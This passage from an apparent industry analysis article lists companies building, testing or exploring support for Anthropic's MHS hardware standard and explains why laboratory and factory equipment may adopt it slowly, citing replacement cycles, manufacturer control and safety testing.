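| Building | MBF Bioscience | Driver for ScanImage, which hundreds of neuroscience laboratories use |
| Building | Raspberry Pi | Several products, after successful tests of a camera driver |
| Building | Tecan | Fluent pipetting robots |
| Testing | Doosan Robotics | Robot arms, including quality checks and tasks shared between robots |
| Testing | QIAGEN | Proof of concept on its QIAsymphony Connect machine |
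| Exploring | Universal Robots | Plans to add support after early access |
| Exploring | Danaher | Discussing uses in instruments and automated laboratories |

Universal Robots has gone further than Danaher by saying it intends to add support. Tetsuwan Scientific, which Anthropic lists as an early user, has already connected MHS to its laboratory platform, but the announcement does not say whether Tetsuwan's customers can use the connection.

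Six companies are building support for MHS, which is a promising start for a standard that outsiders can't read. Tecan and Raspberry Pi are adding it to devices they make. AWS, Hugging Face and MBF Bioscience are adding it to software that controls equipment from many manufacturers, which could make more devices available sooner.

A company that takes part in MHS does not have to use it in everything it makes. Hugging Face launched a robotic duck on the day of the announcement, and Anthropic told Forlini that the duck does not run on MHS.

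### Why hardware may adopt MHS more slowly

If laboratories and factories replaced every machine after 15 years, at a steady rate, they would replace about 7% of their equipment each year. Even if every new machine supported MHS from today, it would take seven and a half years for half the machines in use to support it. Drivers for existing equipment could shorten that time considerably.

Manufacturers also control access to their machines. If a machine lacks a programming interface, its maker usually has to add one, and a maker that sells its own control software may have little reason to help customers use other software.

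Testing takes longer too. A developer can run thousands of tests on a copy of a calendar service in minutes. Simulators can catch some faults in a robot arm's driver, but the developer still has to test it on a real arm. The 300 safety tests estimated earlier would take 50 hours at 10 minutes each, and the arm could do no other work during that time. The manufacturer might have to repeat many of those tests after changing the arm's gripper or internal software. In Europe, a driver that protects people may also need a formal safety assessment under the new machinery rules.

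AI agents could offset some of these delays by writing drivers for machines that laboratories already own. But laboratories outside the preview will have little use for such drivers until Anthropic releases MHS.
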